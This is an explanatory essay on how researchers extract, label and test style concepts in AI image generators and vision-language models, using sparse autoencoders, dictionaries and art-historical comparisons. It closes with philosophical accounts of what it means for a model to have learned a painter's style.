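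Limiting how many entries the network can use at once makes the parts useful. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding is (1.2, 1.6). The network could add 1.2 times the first entry and 1.6 times the second. If it can use only one entry, it has to use 2 times the third. When the same combination recurs in many pictures, training tends to give it its own entry. A dictionary can therefore have many more entries than the embedding has numbers. Researchers expect this to help because a network seems to represent more features than its activations have numbers.

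The entries have no names, so a person or another model looks at the pictures that activate each one most strongly to find out what it stands for. Researchers call each entry a concept, but the training doesn't require it to match a human concept or to be about style. If thick strokes and masts usually appear together, one entry may cover both.

### A painter as a list of concepts

Panda and colleagues built LouvreSAE, a sparse autoencoder for art. They trained it on CLIP embeddings of about 5.15 million images, of which only 81,444 came from WikiArt. Most of the others came from LAION, ImageNet and StyleBreeder, a collection of pictures people made with AI tools. The autoencoder's dictionary has 20,480 concepts, and a picture activates about 32 of them on average. Roughly a fifth of the concepts never activate.

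LouvreSAE's reconstructions captured 73.4% of the variation in the embeddings, and a dictionary four times larger raised this only to 79.6%. The missing variation matters for style because a painter's profile can contain only what the dictionary can represent. If Krog's strokes differ from a follower's only in ways that LouvreSAE fails to reconstruct, the two painters will have the same profile.

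To make a style profile, the program collects pictures by one artist and finds the concepts active in at least a share $P$ of them. If concept $j$ has strength $z_{ij}$ in picture $i$ and is active in $n_j$ of the $N$ pictures, its value in the profile is

$$V_j = \begin{cases} S\,\dfrac{1}{n_j}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ij} & \text{if } n_j/N \ge P \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Panda and colleagues set $P$ to 0.6 and the multiplier $S$ to 5. For five of Krog's pictures, the calculation might look like this:

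| Concept | Strength in each picture | Share active | Average when active | Value in profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thick strokes | 2, 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 |
| fog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| masts | 3, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

The masts drop out because they appear in only two pictures, though they are prominent in one. The fog barely passes the threshold, so it counts as part of her style.

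The decoder then turns the profile back into an embedding. If the entry for thick strokes is (0.03, 0.01) and the entry for fog is (0, 0.02), the result is 10 × (0.03, 0.01) + 5 × (0, 0.02) = (0.3, 0.2). The program doubles this and adds it to the embedding of the picture the user wants to convert. An embedding of (0.5, −0.4) becomes (1.1, 0). Kandinsky 2.2, a generator that takes CLIP image embeddings as input, then produces a picture from the new embedding. With both multipliers, the method adds each concept at ten times its average strength in the artist's work.

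Because a profile is a list, a user can weaken the fog, strengthen the strokes or add two painters' profiles together. Gram matrices and learned tokens don't provide these controls.

A profile also lets researchers compare painters concept by concept. Panda and colleagues compared Paul Cézanne and Pierre-Auguste Renoir, whose styles they consider visually similar. The two share many concepts at different strengths, such as "Thick brushwork", which is stronger in Cézanne, and each has concepts that the other lacks. The comparison shows that the method can separate two related styles in readable terms, but it doesn't test whether those terms are right. The researchers acknowledge that they have no correct answer to check a profile against.

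### What the labels and scores can support

The name "Thick brushwork" comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each concept, the program made a grid of the 12 pictures that activated it most and added a plain white sphere altered by increasing amounts of the concept. Gemini then gave the grid a short label. The sphere helps because a texture that appears on it can't depend on masts or trees. The labels include "Chiaroscuro", "Cross-stitch" and "Pink", but also "Surreal Volumetric Curvature", which may not be much easier to interpret than a number. People checked and refined labels among the 1,000 concepts with the highest average activation, about 5% of the dictionary.

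Panda and colleagues tested the imitations using artists with at least 50 pictures in ArtBench10, a collection of labelled artworks. They built each profile from 40 pictures and kept 10 for testing. They compared LouvreSAE with three other ways of converting a photograph, and with an older dictionary used in the same way.

| Method | Generator | Gram-based style loss, × 10⁻⁵ (lower is better) | CLIP style score (higher is better) | CLIP content score (higher is better) |
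|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | Stable Diffusion XL | 16.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| InstantStyle | Stable Diffusion XL | 2.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Older dictionary (FeatureLab) | Kandinsky 2.2 | 2.18 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LouvreSAE scores best on both style measures. It takes about 35 seconds to build a profile and produce a picture, compared with 60 seconds for StyleShot and 690 for B-LoRA. However, it kept less of the photograph's content than InstantStyle on another measure, which compares VGG-19 activations. The researchers argue that some of this change is desirable because a painter's style can include layout and perspective.

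The comparison has weaknesses. Gram-based scores have agreed poorly with human ratings elsewhere. Here, the older dictionary beat InstantStyle on the Gram score even though the researchers thought the dictionary altered the subject more than the style, so some of LouvreSAE's lead may come from Kandinsky 2.2 or from the steering procedure. InstantStyle and StyleShot also used one style picture at a time, while a LouvreSAE profile drew on 40. B-LoRA ran with its style setting at 0.5, which may have lowered its score.

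The CLIP style score compares each result with the text "A painting in [artist's name] signature style". Like the style descriptor, it may measure an artist's usual subjects as well as the style. When the researchers lowered the threshold $P$ from 0.6 to 0.4, the Gram-based loss improved from 1.73 to 1.55 and the CLIP style score rose from 0.270 to 0.280. At 0.8, both were worse. By the researchers' definition, a stricter threshold should give a purer style, yet the results scored worse. The stricter threshold may have discarded real features of the artists' styles that they used only sometimes, or the scores may partly measure the subjects that a looser threshold lets in.

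LouvreSAE also analyzes only the embedding that goes into the generator. Kandinsky 2.2 turns a feature such as "Thick brushwork" into strokes, and LouvreSAE's dictionary doesn't show how. If two painters' works had identical CLIP embeddings, their imitations would be identical too, even if the generator could draw the two styles differently.

### Dictionaries inside generators

Other researchers have trained dictionaries on the activations of the generators themselves. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) did this with FLUX.1 Schnell, which has 12 billion weights. They mostly used a layer about halfway through the model. They found a concept for anime style. Adding it changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect when the prompt was "A person".

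This result suggests that a style concept can't always be adjusted independently of content. If the anime concept could be, it should turn a person into an anime character. The researchers suggest that a later layer can do little with a concept unrelated to what earlier layers have already put in the picture. Adding concepts at every step of generation also produced visible artefacts, so the researchers added them in only the first five of seven steps.

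A style may also enter at a particular point during generation. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, designed a dictionary to show when something enters. They recorded one layer's activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation. Much of each later recording is predictable from the one before, so they kept the first recording and only the part of the others that a simple prediction missed. They then trained the dictionary on the whole sequence.

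With this method, 64% of the concepts acted mainly at one stage, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on the unaltered recordings. When the researchers changed the prompt partway through, such as from "cat" to "tiger", they could identify the moment of the change from the five concepts that changed most 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the dictionary reconstructed only 47% of the variation in the activations, while the ordinary one reconstructed 58%. Yeung and colleagues' examples are objects and areas of a scene, such as a necklace and a patch of grass. Researchers could apply the method to painters' styles to test whether brushwork appears later than composition, as one would expect if generators settle coarse structure first and details last.

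A high reconstruction score can also be misleading. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 dictionaries on two fast generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One dictionary for an early layer reconstructed 99.97% of the variation using only 1.5% of its 18,432 entries. Shabalin and colleagues found that without careful rescaling of FLUX's activations, over 99% of the entries were dead, yet such dictionaries could still reconstruct more than 60% of the variation. A few directions account for most of the variation in these layers. A painter's characteristic strokes could depend on much smaller differences, and a dictionary can miss almost all of these and still score well.

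### Does changing a concept change only the style?

Xu and colleagues tested this by trying to suppress ten styles, including mosaic, watercolour and Van Gogh. For each style, they chose the concept whose share of the total activation was most distinctive of it. Whenever that concept exceeded a threshold during generation, the program multiplied its strength by a negative number, pushing the picture away from the style. They then had a classifier name the style of each picture. The following table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognised the style, based on 40 pictures per style for each generator:

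| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100.0 | 32.5 |
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Van Gogh | 100.0 | 52.5 |
| Ukiyo-e | 75.0 | 2.5 |
| Blossom Season | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Watercolor | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Comic Etch | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Pop Art | 5.0 | 92.5 |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Neon Lines | 2.5 | 90.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 44.0 |

Suppressing a concept chosen for a different style gave averages of only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect was mostly specific to the chosen concept. Suppression also did little damage to other styles or to objects. With one style suppressed, the classifier still recognised the other nine about 96% of the time in SANA-Sprint and 95% in Nitro-1-PixArt. Another classifier recognised the objects in plain pictures 92.5% and 97% of the time.

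These results are the best cases, because Xu and colleagues tried 15 dictionaries for each generator and picked the one that suppressed the target style most while keeping both recognition rates at 90% or above. They picked it using the same pictures they report results for. Other dictionaries suppressed the style more but did more harm. One for SANA-Sprint removed the target style 89.2% of the time, but recognition of the other styles fell to 78.7%.

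The differences between the two columns suggest that a style has no natural set of parts that would appear in every dictionary. One concept was enough to suppress Neon Lines in Nitro-1-PixArt but had almost no effect in SANA-Sprint, and Mosaic showed roughly the reverse. A style may be spread over several concepts in one generator and concentrated in one in the other. The selection rule may also have picked a concept that accompanies the style without producing it.

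The percentages overstate how completely the styles disappeared. The researchers show pictures that still have visible brushwork, mosaic structure or saturated colour even though the classifier assigned them to another style. Recognising an object is also a lenient test of whether a picture's content survived, since a cat is still recognisable if its pose and surroundings change.

Choosing the concepts in advance does not guarantee clean edits either. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each attribute on a fixed list, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own part of the dictionary. They trained it on about 1,500 prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They inspected more than 50 pictures, and changing dark hair to blond worked in all of them, but the edits sometimes changed other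 things too. Hair colour is an easy case because it has a name and a location. A painter's manner affects the whole picture, which leaves no unchanged region for comparison.

### Simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and some evidence suggests that simpler methods work as well for images. Shabalin and colleagues compared theirs with a dictionary of activations copied from the training data. The copying program adds an activation whenever the existing dictionary reconstructs it badly, and it can finish in minutes. When a model described the concepts and then used its descriptions to sort new images, the two methods did about equally well. The copied dictionary also generally reconstructed activations better for its size.

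The copied dictionary may suit style better than the sparse autoencoder's. When the researchers inspected the concepts by hand, those in the copied dictionary usually stood for general attributes such as colours and textures, while the sparse autoencoder's usually stood for objects such as hats and faces. Their automatic score didn't reflect this difference, so a dictionary can score highly for readable concepts even if few of them describe style.

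Xu and colleagues used another simple method as a benchmark for local edits, such as turning a green dress red. They generated one picture from the original prompt and one from a prompt describing the desired result, then took the difference between their average activations in the relevant region. Adding this difference worked better than adding a single concept. Concepts chosen with their better selection method achieved 69 to 82% of the same improvement on average, depending on the generator. Subtraction had an advantage because it used a picture of the desired result that the generator had already made. But the concepts had an advantage too, because the researchers used the same vision model to choose the concept, set its strength and score the picture.

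Dictionaries can also discard information that the original embedding contains. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to name objects in photographs, using either DINOv2's embeddings or the concepts of a sparse autoencoder trained on those embeddings. They tested the classifiers on other sets of images. Classifiers using the concepts did slightly better on pencil sketches, at 63.4% against 62.2%, and also on three sets of photographs. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, they scored 66.3%, against 75.2% for classifiers using the embeddings.

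That test is about recognising subjects, so it doesn't show how much information about style the concepts lose. The autoencoder in that test was also trained only on ImageNet's photographs, whereas LouvreSAE's training data includes a great deal of art. A direct check on LouvreSAE would be to average the CLIP embeddings of 40 Krog pictures, subtract the average for other painters, and add the difference to a photograph's embedding without using a dictionary. Panda and colleagues don't make this comparison, so their results don't show whether the dictionary improves the imitation or only makes the profile easier to read and adjust.

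## Whether a model's concepts match those of art historians

Art historians have their own terms for style and can judge whether a model's concepts correspond to those terms. This is a stricter test than finding a plausible name for a learned concept, because a model may still divide up art differently from people even when its concepts can be named.

### Wölfflin's pairs in early networks

Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of this kind in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*. They trained several image-recognition networks to sort about 77,000 WikiArt paintings into 20 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism and Pop Art. The networks received only the pictures and their style labels, without dates or information about how the styles were related. The best network labelled 63.7% of the test paintings correctly.

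The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the networks' activations differed between paintings. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each painting has a position along each direction. Art historians had rated 1,000 paintings from 1 to 5 on each of Wölfflin's five pairs, such as linear versus painterly.

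In a version of the network ResNet, positions along the first direction correlated at 0.53 with the ratings for plane or recession, and positions along the second correlated at 0.48 with the ratings for linear or painterly. The same two pairs matched best in every network for which the researchers report these figures, though some correlations were as low as 0.26.

The networks had also recovered an approximate chronology. When the researchers plotted the paintings along the first two directions for the network AlexNet, the paintings formed a rough circle from the Renaissance through Baroque and Impressionism to abstract art and Pop Art, back near the Renaissance. A painting's angle around the circle had a correlation of 0.69 with its date. Elgammal and colleagues attributed the closed circle to the clear outlines and flat arrangements that Renaissance and much twentieth-century painting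 share.

The directions match Wölfflin's concepts, but only loosely. A correlation of 0.53 means that the ratings account for about 28% of the variation along that direction (0.53²). In every network, one of the first five directions had almost no correlation with any of his pairs. In AlexNet, such a direction separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, a distinction that art historians make but Wölfflin's terms apparently don't describe.

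The researchers found that fewer than ten directions covered 95% of the variation and took this to be a property of art history itself. This broader conclusion is less secure, because they had added two small layers to each network to encourage a compact result. Without those layers, ResNet needed 491 directions instead of 6.

They also concluded that the networks did not sort pictures by subject matter, because Renaissance pictures, which are mostly religious, lay close to modern ones. Yet they described the first direction as running from figurative to abstract art, which is partly a difference in what pictures depict. Two groups that lie close together along two directions can also be far apart along others.

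A network can represent a distinction without linking it to Wölfflin's word for it. In *WP-CLIP*, Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025) tested for this link in CLIP by checking whether its embedding of a picture was closer to its embedding of "Linear" or "Painterly", and did the same for Wölfflin's other pairs. CLIP's scores for 800 generated pictures had almost no correlation with people's ratings on the same terms (−0.06 to 0.06). After further training on 1,000 rated paintings, the correlations ranged from 0.30 for multiplicity or unity to 0.57 for linear or painterly.

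The first result shows only that CLIP didn't link Wölfflin's words to his five principles. Its training captions probably use "open" and "closed" much more often for doors and shops than for compositions. CLIP could still have learned the principles, although Ghildyal and colleagues took the result to mean that its original training had not captured them.

A more advanced model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on one pair of concepts. The researchers showed it two pictures at a time and asked, for example, which was more linear. On linear versus painterly, it chose correctly 85% of the time when the pictures' ratings were fairly close and 90% when they were further apart. On the other four pairs of concepts it scored between 40% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on only 20 comparisons, and newer models may do better.

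### How a vision-language model recognises a style

These studies looked for categories that Wölfflin had already chosen. Limpijankit and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and art historians centred on Columbia University, instead extracted whatever concepts a model used and asked art historians for their views on them. Noam Elcott, an art historian who co-leads the project, told Columbia News that there was no reason to assume that neural networks see and understand style as people do (*An Interdisciplinary Project Investigates Art Images and AI*, 2026).

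The main experiment used 2,500 WikiArt paintings, split equally among Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. Qwen3, an open vision-language model, picked the right style 71% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-5 and 39% for the older LLaVA-1.5. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some of this success could come from text about well-known works in the training data. According to Columbia News, the team therefore plans to test models on pictures of architecture from Columbia's collection that nobody has scraped for training.

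To find Qwen3's concepts, the researchers cut each painting into a grid of 16 patches, 40,000 in all, and asked the model to name the style of each patch. They recorded the activations in a late layer as the model began its answer. They used these activations to learn a dictionary of 128 concepts, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. The dictionary gives the strength of each concept in each patch.

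A simple classifier given only the strengths of the 128 concepts could predict Qwen3's answer for about 95% of patches. This is weaker evidence for the individual concepts than it seems, because accuracy was still 89% with a dictionary of only eight concepts. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model named a style, so a concept may partly represent the answer "Baroque" instead of anything visible in the patch.

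Interventions provide better evidence that the model uses the concepts. The researchers subtracted a concept from the model's activations $h$ while it was classifying a painting:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,a\,v$$

Here $v$ is the concept, $a$ is its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. They compared removing a concept with subtracting random directions of the same size. Removing a concept lowered the model's score for an average of 1.14 of the five styles and raised it for the rest, so most concepts supported a single style. For example, one concept that combined human figures, drapery and strong contrasts of light and shade supported Baroque.

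The researchers also blurred the parts of a painting that contained the concepts tied to a style. This lowered the model's confidence in that style more than blurring random parts did. In one painting that the model classified as Romantic, the relevant parts showed a ship, blue water and birds. The model evidently relied on those parts, but it may have been responding to what they depict rather than how they are painted.

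### What the art historians thought of the concepts

Six art historians from the team, both graduate students and faculty, examined the 128 concepts. For each concept, three of them saw the 24 patches that activated it most, wrote up to three short labels, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the patches belonged together. For 93 concepts (73%), a majority of the raters gave a score of 3 or more.

That threshold is lenient, since a 3 on the rating form meant "some shared elements". The historians also agreed only moderately with one another (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

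Few of the coherent concepts belonged mainly to one historical style. Most grouped patches that had similar forms, such as colours or textures, or that showed similar things, and many did both. Since period labels cover content as well as form, a concept for religious figures could be a legitimate clue that a painting is from the Renaissance, but it would be much less useful for painting a lighthouse in a Renaissance style.

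In another test, art historians looked at a painting and named its style, then saw three of the model's concepts. Some were linked to the model's prediction, and the others were chosen at random from the inactive ones. The historians judged whether each concept appeared in the painting and how relevant it was to the style. They then saw the model's prediction and answered the same questions again.

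Of 75 concepts that the model had linked to its prediction, the historians judged 13 (17%) to be absent from the painting, compared with 70% of the random concepts. They judged 22 of the 75 (29%) to be irrelevant to the style.

The size of the mismatch is uncertain. Another version of the paper reports a closer match, with 5 of 80 concepts absent from the painting and 8 of 80 irrelevant to the model's prediction. The historians judged 90% of the concepts relevant in that version, compared with 71% in the other. They were also on the research team, and outsiders might have been less willing to find a connection.

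The historians did not provide a fixed standard for the model to meet, either. When they named the paintings' styles, their agreement with one another was again only 0.52, by a slightly different measure. They also objected to many of the WikiArt labels the researchers used to check the model's answers.

### Mixed concepts and too much attention to subjects

A concept can combine features that a historian would treat separately. All the top patches for one concept came from Rococo works, and most also showed women. The historians could recognise both the style and the subject, but the patches don't show which of them activates the concept.

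The historians may also focus on a different visual feature from the one the model uses. The model correctly classified a painting by John Singer Sargent as Realism, but the historians tended to call its most active concept irrelevant. The patches for that concept didn't come mainly from Realist works and showed nothing depicted in the painting. Two of the historians later looked again and noticed that the patches and the painting had similar contrasts of dark and light.

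This explanation is plausible, but the historians found it after learning that the concept was active, and many paintings contain strong contrasts. A better test would be to soften the contrasts in the Sargent while leaving its subject unchanged. If the historians were right, the concept should be less active.

The other kind of mismatch occurs when the model relies too heavily on what a picture depicts. One concept responded to trees and forests, and the historians described it only in those terms. Most of its top patches came from works labelled Realism, but when the concept was active, the model predicted Romanticism far too often. The association is partly reasonable because nature is important in much Romantic art, but Realists painted forests too, so a forest alone doesn't distinguish the two styles.

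The experiment may exaggerate this bias. The historians point out that the difference between Realism and Romanticism depends largely on a painting's overall subject, which nobody can see in a sixteenth of the canvas. A model shown only a few branches may have to guess the style from them. Even so, the forest concept is hard to reconcile with Elgammal and colleagues' view that networks trained on style labels ignore subject matter. The two studies used different models, so findings about the older networks may not apply to Qwen3.

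Qwen3 was also only recognising styles. An image generator has to produce the whole picture, so it can't rely on one telling detail as a classifier can. Its concepts may be finer than Qwen3's or may divide up style differently, but the Columbia study doesn't test either possibility.

### Who should write the labels

Expert labels are slow to collect, so Limpijankit and colleagues tried four ways to label concepts automatically. The simplest used Qwen3's output layer to find the ten words most closely associated with a concept. In the most successful method, GPT-5.2 described each of the 20 patches that activated the concept most, then condensed the descriptions into one label. GPT-5.4 compared the labels in pairs and chose the one that better matched what the art historians had written. The condensed labels won 92% of their comparisons, while the word lists won 21%.

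These percentages rank the automatic methods against one another, but they don't show how often a machine's label was as good as a historian's. The model that judged the labels also came from the same family as the model that wrote them. Individual examples are more informative. For one concept, the historians wrote "hazy soft skies; loose impressionistic brushwork". The machine's label described a vague horizon, indistinct silhouettes and muted tones with soft gradients. It is longer and captures much of the same look, but only implies the brushwork.

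The machine's labels were worse when a concept had no clear meaning. For one such concept, the historians wrote "no discernible correlation; human figures". The machine's label was about dimly lit interiors, shadowed figures, tense moments and strong backlighting, a pattern that the historians could not find. The researchers therefore recommend automatic labels only for coherent concepts, so somebody still has to check whether a concept is coherent.

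Labels can also come from what experts have already written. Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, built a dictionary of 1,000 concepts from 39,353 paintings in museum collections. For each concept, their program finds the 40 closest paintings and collects the titles and descriptions museums have published for them. A small language model scores each passage, rating comments about line, colour, light or brushwork highly and comments about ownership or dates poorly. GPT-5.1 then writes a label, using only observations that recur across several paintings.

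One of the resulting concepts represents low horizons and billowing clouds. Its four strongest examples are two landscapes by Aelbert Cuyp, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter, and two by Richard Wilson, an eighteenth-century Welsh painter. Wilson collected Cuyp's work, so the concept may reflect Cuyp's influence on him. Like Krog's fog, the clouds could count as subject or style.

These concepts closely fit the language of art history partly because Walton and Harth trained their vision network to predict embeddings of each painting's date, culture, artist and description from the image alone. The concepts' agreement with the curators is therefore not independent. A label may also describe something that the 40 paintings share but that doesn't activate the concept. Heatmaps of where a concept is strongest help to check this. For the cloud concept, they are weaker over figures, buildings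 and trees.

The system can also write a full description of a painting, in which most sentences must cite concepts. Walton and Harth think its comparisons of paintings approach expert judgement, and they show that it dates a forged Vermeer by Han van Meegeren to the twentieth century. But they present only a handful of chosen cases, without scores from independent experts. GPT-5.1 also receives the painting as input when it revises the description, so it may recognise a famous work without help from the concepts.

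Neither project shows that a good label is enough to reproduce a style. "Hazy soft skies; loose impressionistic brushwork" is coherent and probably accurate, but it fits Monet and many other painters. LouvreSAE's imitations don't test the labels, because they were made from the concepts' numerical entries and strengths, and the labels only helped people read the profiles. A direct test would give the labels for a painter's concepts to illustrators who had never seen the painter's work, then ask art historians to pick out the resulting pictures from imitations of similar painters.

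## What imitation shows about what a model has learned

If a generator could turn a historian's labels into convincing imitations of Krog's work, people would probably say it had learned Krog's style. That could mean several things, and a convincing picture is good evidence for only some of them.

### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim about the generator | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It reproduces the style's typical surfaces. | Judges attribute its harbours to Krog, and the pictures are not copies of hers. |
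| It applies the manner to new subjects. | Judges who ignore the subject also attribute its giraffes and night scenes to her. |
| It holds a reusable internal variable for the style. | Changing that variable adds or removes the style across many subjects and changes little else. |
| It grasps why the artist worked that way. | It makes the choices her aims would lead to, even where these differ from her usual surfaces. |

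The check against copying matters because a generator that had memorised forty of Krog's harbour paintings could return one with a boat moved, and any judge would attribute it to her. Requesting a subject she never painted, such as a giraffe, makes copying unlikely but leaves no painting of hers to compare with the result. Researchers could instead choose a living artist who has taken up a new subject since the generator was trained. They could request that subject in the artist's style and ask people who know the new works how close the generator came.

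To show that a generator uses an internal variable for an artist's style, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the picture changes. A program may be able to read the artist's name from the activations even if that information doesn't affect the picture. The experiments that added or suppressed single concepts ran this test, with mixed results. A learned token can be reused across subjects, but because somebody had to search for it, it doesn't show that the generator was using the same variable before the search. Researchers could also check whether the token and the artist's name change the same activations.

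To test whether a generator has learned an artist's reasons, researchers need cases where her aim would lead her to break a habit. Suppose Krog leaves thin gaps of bare canvas because she wants daylight to seem to come from behind the paint. In a night scene, with no daylight to suggest, she might close the gaps. A generator that had only linked gaps with her name would leave them in. One correct night scene could be luck, so the test would need many such cases. A written explanation would be weaker evidence, because a language model could have taken it from a critic.

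A later claim among the four can be true of someone even when an earlier one is not. For example, a critic may understand exactly why Krog left the gaps but be unable to paint a boat.

### A historian's label or a painter's capacity

In "Pictorial Style: Two Views" (1979), the philosopher Richard Wollheim distinguished two uses of the word "style", general and individual. General styles, such as those of a period or a school, are classifications that reflect the interests of historians. An individual style is a capacity of the painter, made up of what Wollheim called style processes, in which the painter is disposed to use some of the available resources, such as line or colour, in a rule-like way. David Davies summarises the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Art, Style and Genre in* (2005).

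Wollheim treats the two differently because an individual style has to explain a painter's work. Krog's disposition to leave gaps causes the gaps in her pictures and explains why the pictures belong together, whereas the label "Impressionism" doesn't cause any feature of a painting. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artistic style* (1998), Jenefer Robinson writes that Wollheim thought of the processes behind an individual style as physically embodied in a painter's motor habits and motor memory.

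A network that sorts paintings into Baroque and Rococo has learned a historian's label in this sense. A generator with a reusable variable for Krog's style has something closer to a style process, because the variable helps cause the features of new pictures. But Krog's disposition guides her hand as she paints, while the variable affects how a program removes noise. Because very different processes can leave the same gaps, successful imitation is evidence that the generator can produce what Krog's capacity produces, but it reveals little about how she did it.

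Davies also reports a reason why no checklist of stylistic features could be complete. Robinson and another philosopher, Kendall Walton, argue that a feature belongs to a style only because the artist uses it in a characteristic way. Bare canvas, for example, may be central to Krog's style but accidental in another painter's work. A list that left out how each painter used the features would miss this difference.

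### How a picture seems to have been made

In his 1979 essay "Style and the Products and Processes of Art", Walton argues that a work's style depends on how the work appears to have been made. Currie explains in *The agency in art* (2021) that Walton was attacking a "cobbler model" of art, on which how a picture was made matters no more to a viewer than how shoes were made matters to their wearer. Walton thought that calling a picture's style timid or flamboyant involves the impression that somebody made it timidly or flamboyantly.

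This account suits imitation better than Wollheim's, because a picture can appear to come from a quick hand and a loaded brush even when neither was involved. It also makes sense of Tom Chamberlain's complaint that the pastiches of his drawings lacked "hand", since they did not look as if anyone had spent hours on them.

Appearance alone can't give an object a style. Half Dome, a granite mountain in Yosemite, looks as if a giant bread knife had sliced it, yet Walton denied that natural objects have styles. Currie proposes that an object has a style only if somebody made it, and that which style it has depends partly on how it seems to have been made. That appearance must also be a non-accidental result of how the object was really made. A generated Krog arguably meets this last condition, since its look of quick strokes comes from the generator's training on pictures with quick strokes. It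 is harder to say whether running a program counts as making something in the sense that separates paintings from mountains.

Currie also points out that many words for style do not describe how a work was made. A painter can produce a balanced picture without working in a balanced way. Testing whether imitations look as if they were made the way Krog made her work would therefore cover only part of her style.

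Some philosophers would deny that the imitation has a style, however good it looked. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Arthur Danto as holding that style is a genuine expression of the artist's self, so a forgery has none even if nobody can distinguish it from the original. If Danto is right, comparing pictures can never show that a generator has a style, because that depends entirely on where the pictures came from. Researchers could still ask which of the four claims are true of the generator, because none of them requires its pictures to express anything.

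### Reasons the artist may not be able to state

In *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, Hopkins and Riggle (2021) suggest that the reasons behind an artist's individual style might be her ideals for her work, such as making it bold, calming or clean. They hold that a work is in her individual style if it expresses those ideals, which it can do only if they helped to shape it. A general style such as impressionism doesn't have this requirement, because a picture can be impressionist just by having suitable features, whatever its maker wanted.

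Hopkins and Riggle distinguish whether a work is in a certain style from whose style it is, so someone else, such as a follower who shared her ideals, could work in Krog's style. It is less clear whether a generator could. Krog's ideals shaped her pictures, and her pictures shaped the generator's weights, so her ideals influenced the result only indirectly. They leave open whether a computer's work can have style, and suggest that people may see style there only because they know it from human work.

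On their account, an artist's ideals may become definite only as she works, and she may understand them only when the picture is finished. It would therefore be unfair to require a model to state reasons that Krog could not have stated herself. But ideals set a standard that the artist can fail to meet, so what she rejects is evidence of them. A researcher could collect drafts she abandoned and versions she kept, then test whether a model that had seen neither could tell which she kept.

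The reasons also need not match the artist's biography. Hopkins and Riggle discuss Robinson's example of Tolstoy, who was arguably quarrelsome and intolerant but whose *Anna Karenina* expresses compassion. Robinson and Walton therefore connect style with the personality an artist appears to have, judging from the work. On their view, a model could learn the point of Krog's gaps without access to her diary.

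### Whether a style needs its history

In *Style-Aware Generative Models* (2026), Gwern describes style much more broadly, as a package that includes images and techniques but also names, rivalries, and adoption by artists and audiences. He accepts that generators can, in some sense, create every possible style, because they can represent almost any image with little loss. But he denies that sampling images amounts to inventing a style.

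Gwern's example is "Shrimp Jesus", a notorious look of mass-produced AI pictures that he traces to DALL·E 3. He thinks faulty training on people's preferences made the generator default to this look, and that people recognised it as a style only when they saw the pictures as a whole. The generator could not produce what he calls "a response to Shrimp Jesus after that soon got boring".

That is a claim about inventing styles, and it leaves open whether a model must know a style's history to possess it. A student who spent a year in a room with 300 undated Krogs, and heard nothing about her life, her rivals or her critics, might well learn to paint orchards that Krog's friends would accept as hers. So a painter can reproduce her surfaces or apply her manner to new subjects without knowing the history, and there is no obvious reason why an internal variable would require it either.

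Gwern's definition does not fit Krog's own case well. If she had worked alone and shown nobody her pictures, she would have had no rivals, followers or audience, but she could still have had a style in Wollheim's sense. The definition describes movements such as Impressionism better than it describes one painter's manner.

History matters more for understanding the reasons behind a style. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what a style expresses depends on where it occurs in the history of style. In 1874, leaving dabs of paint visible defied an academic preference for smooth finish. A painter who does it today is using a look familiar from calendars. The dabs may be identical, but someone who didn't know what else each painter could have done would misunderstand at least one painter's choice. Inventing a successor to a style requires similar knowledge, because the new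 style has to respond to what people have already seen.

Researchers can recover some of this history from pictures alone. Elgammal and colleagues trained networks that put paintings into a rough chronological order without receiving any dates. But the order does not show who had seen whose work. Gwern proposes training an embedding to place works close together if they were made at about the same time, and far apart if they were not, even when they look alike. Researchers would use it to build a graph of influences, then sample new works that move forward in time from an existing style. In the fullest version of the proposal, simulated artists would respond to one another's work while simulated critics and audiences selected what survived.

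No experiment has yet shown that this would work. The dates rule out later works influencing earlier ones, but two painters active in the same year may never have heard of each other. Gwern himself objects that visual similarity is poor evidence of influence, and closeness in time is poor evidence too. He expects the graph's links to look more certain than they are, and would treat the surprising ones as hypotheses to investigate.

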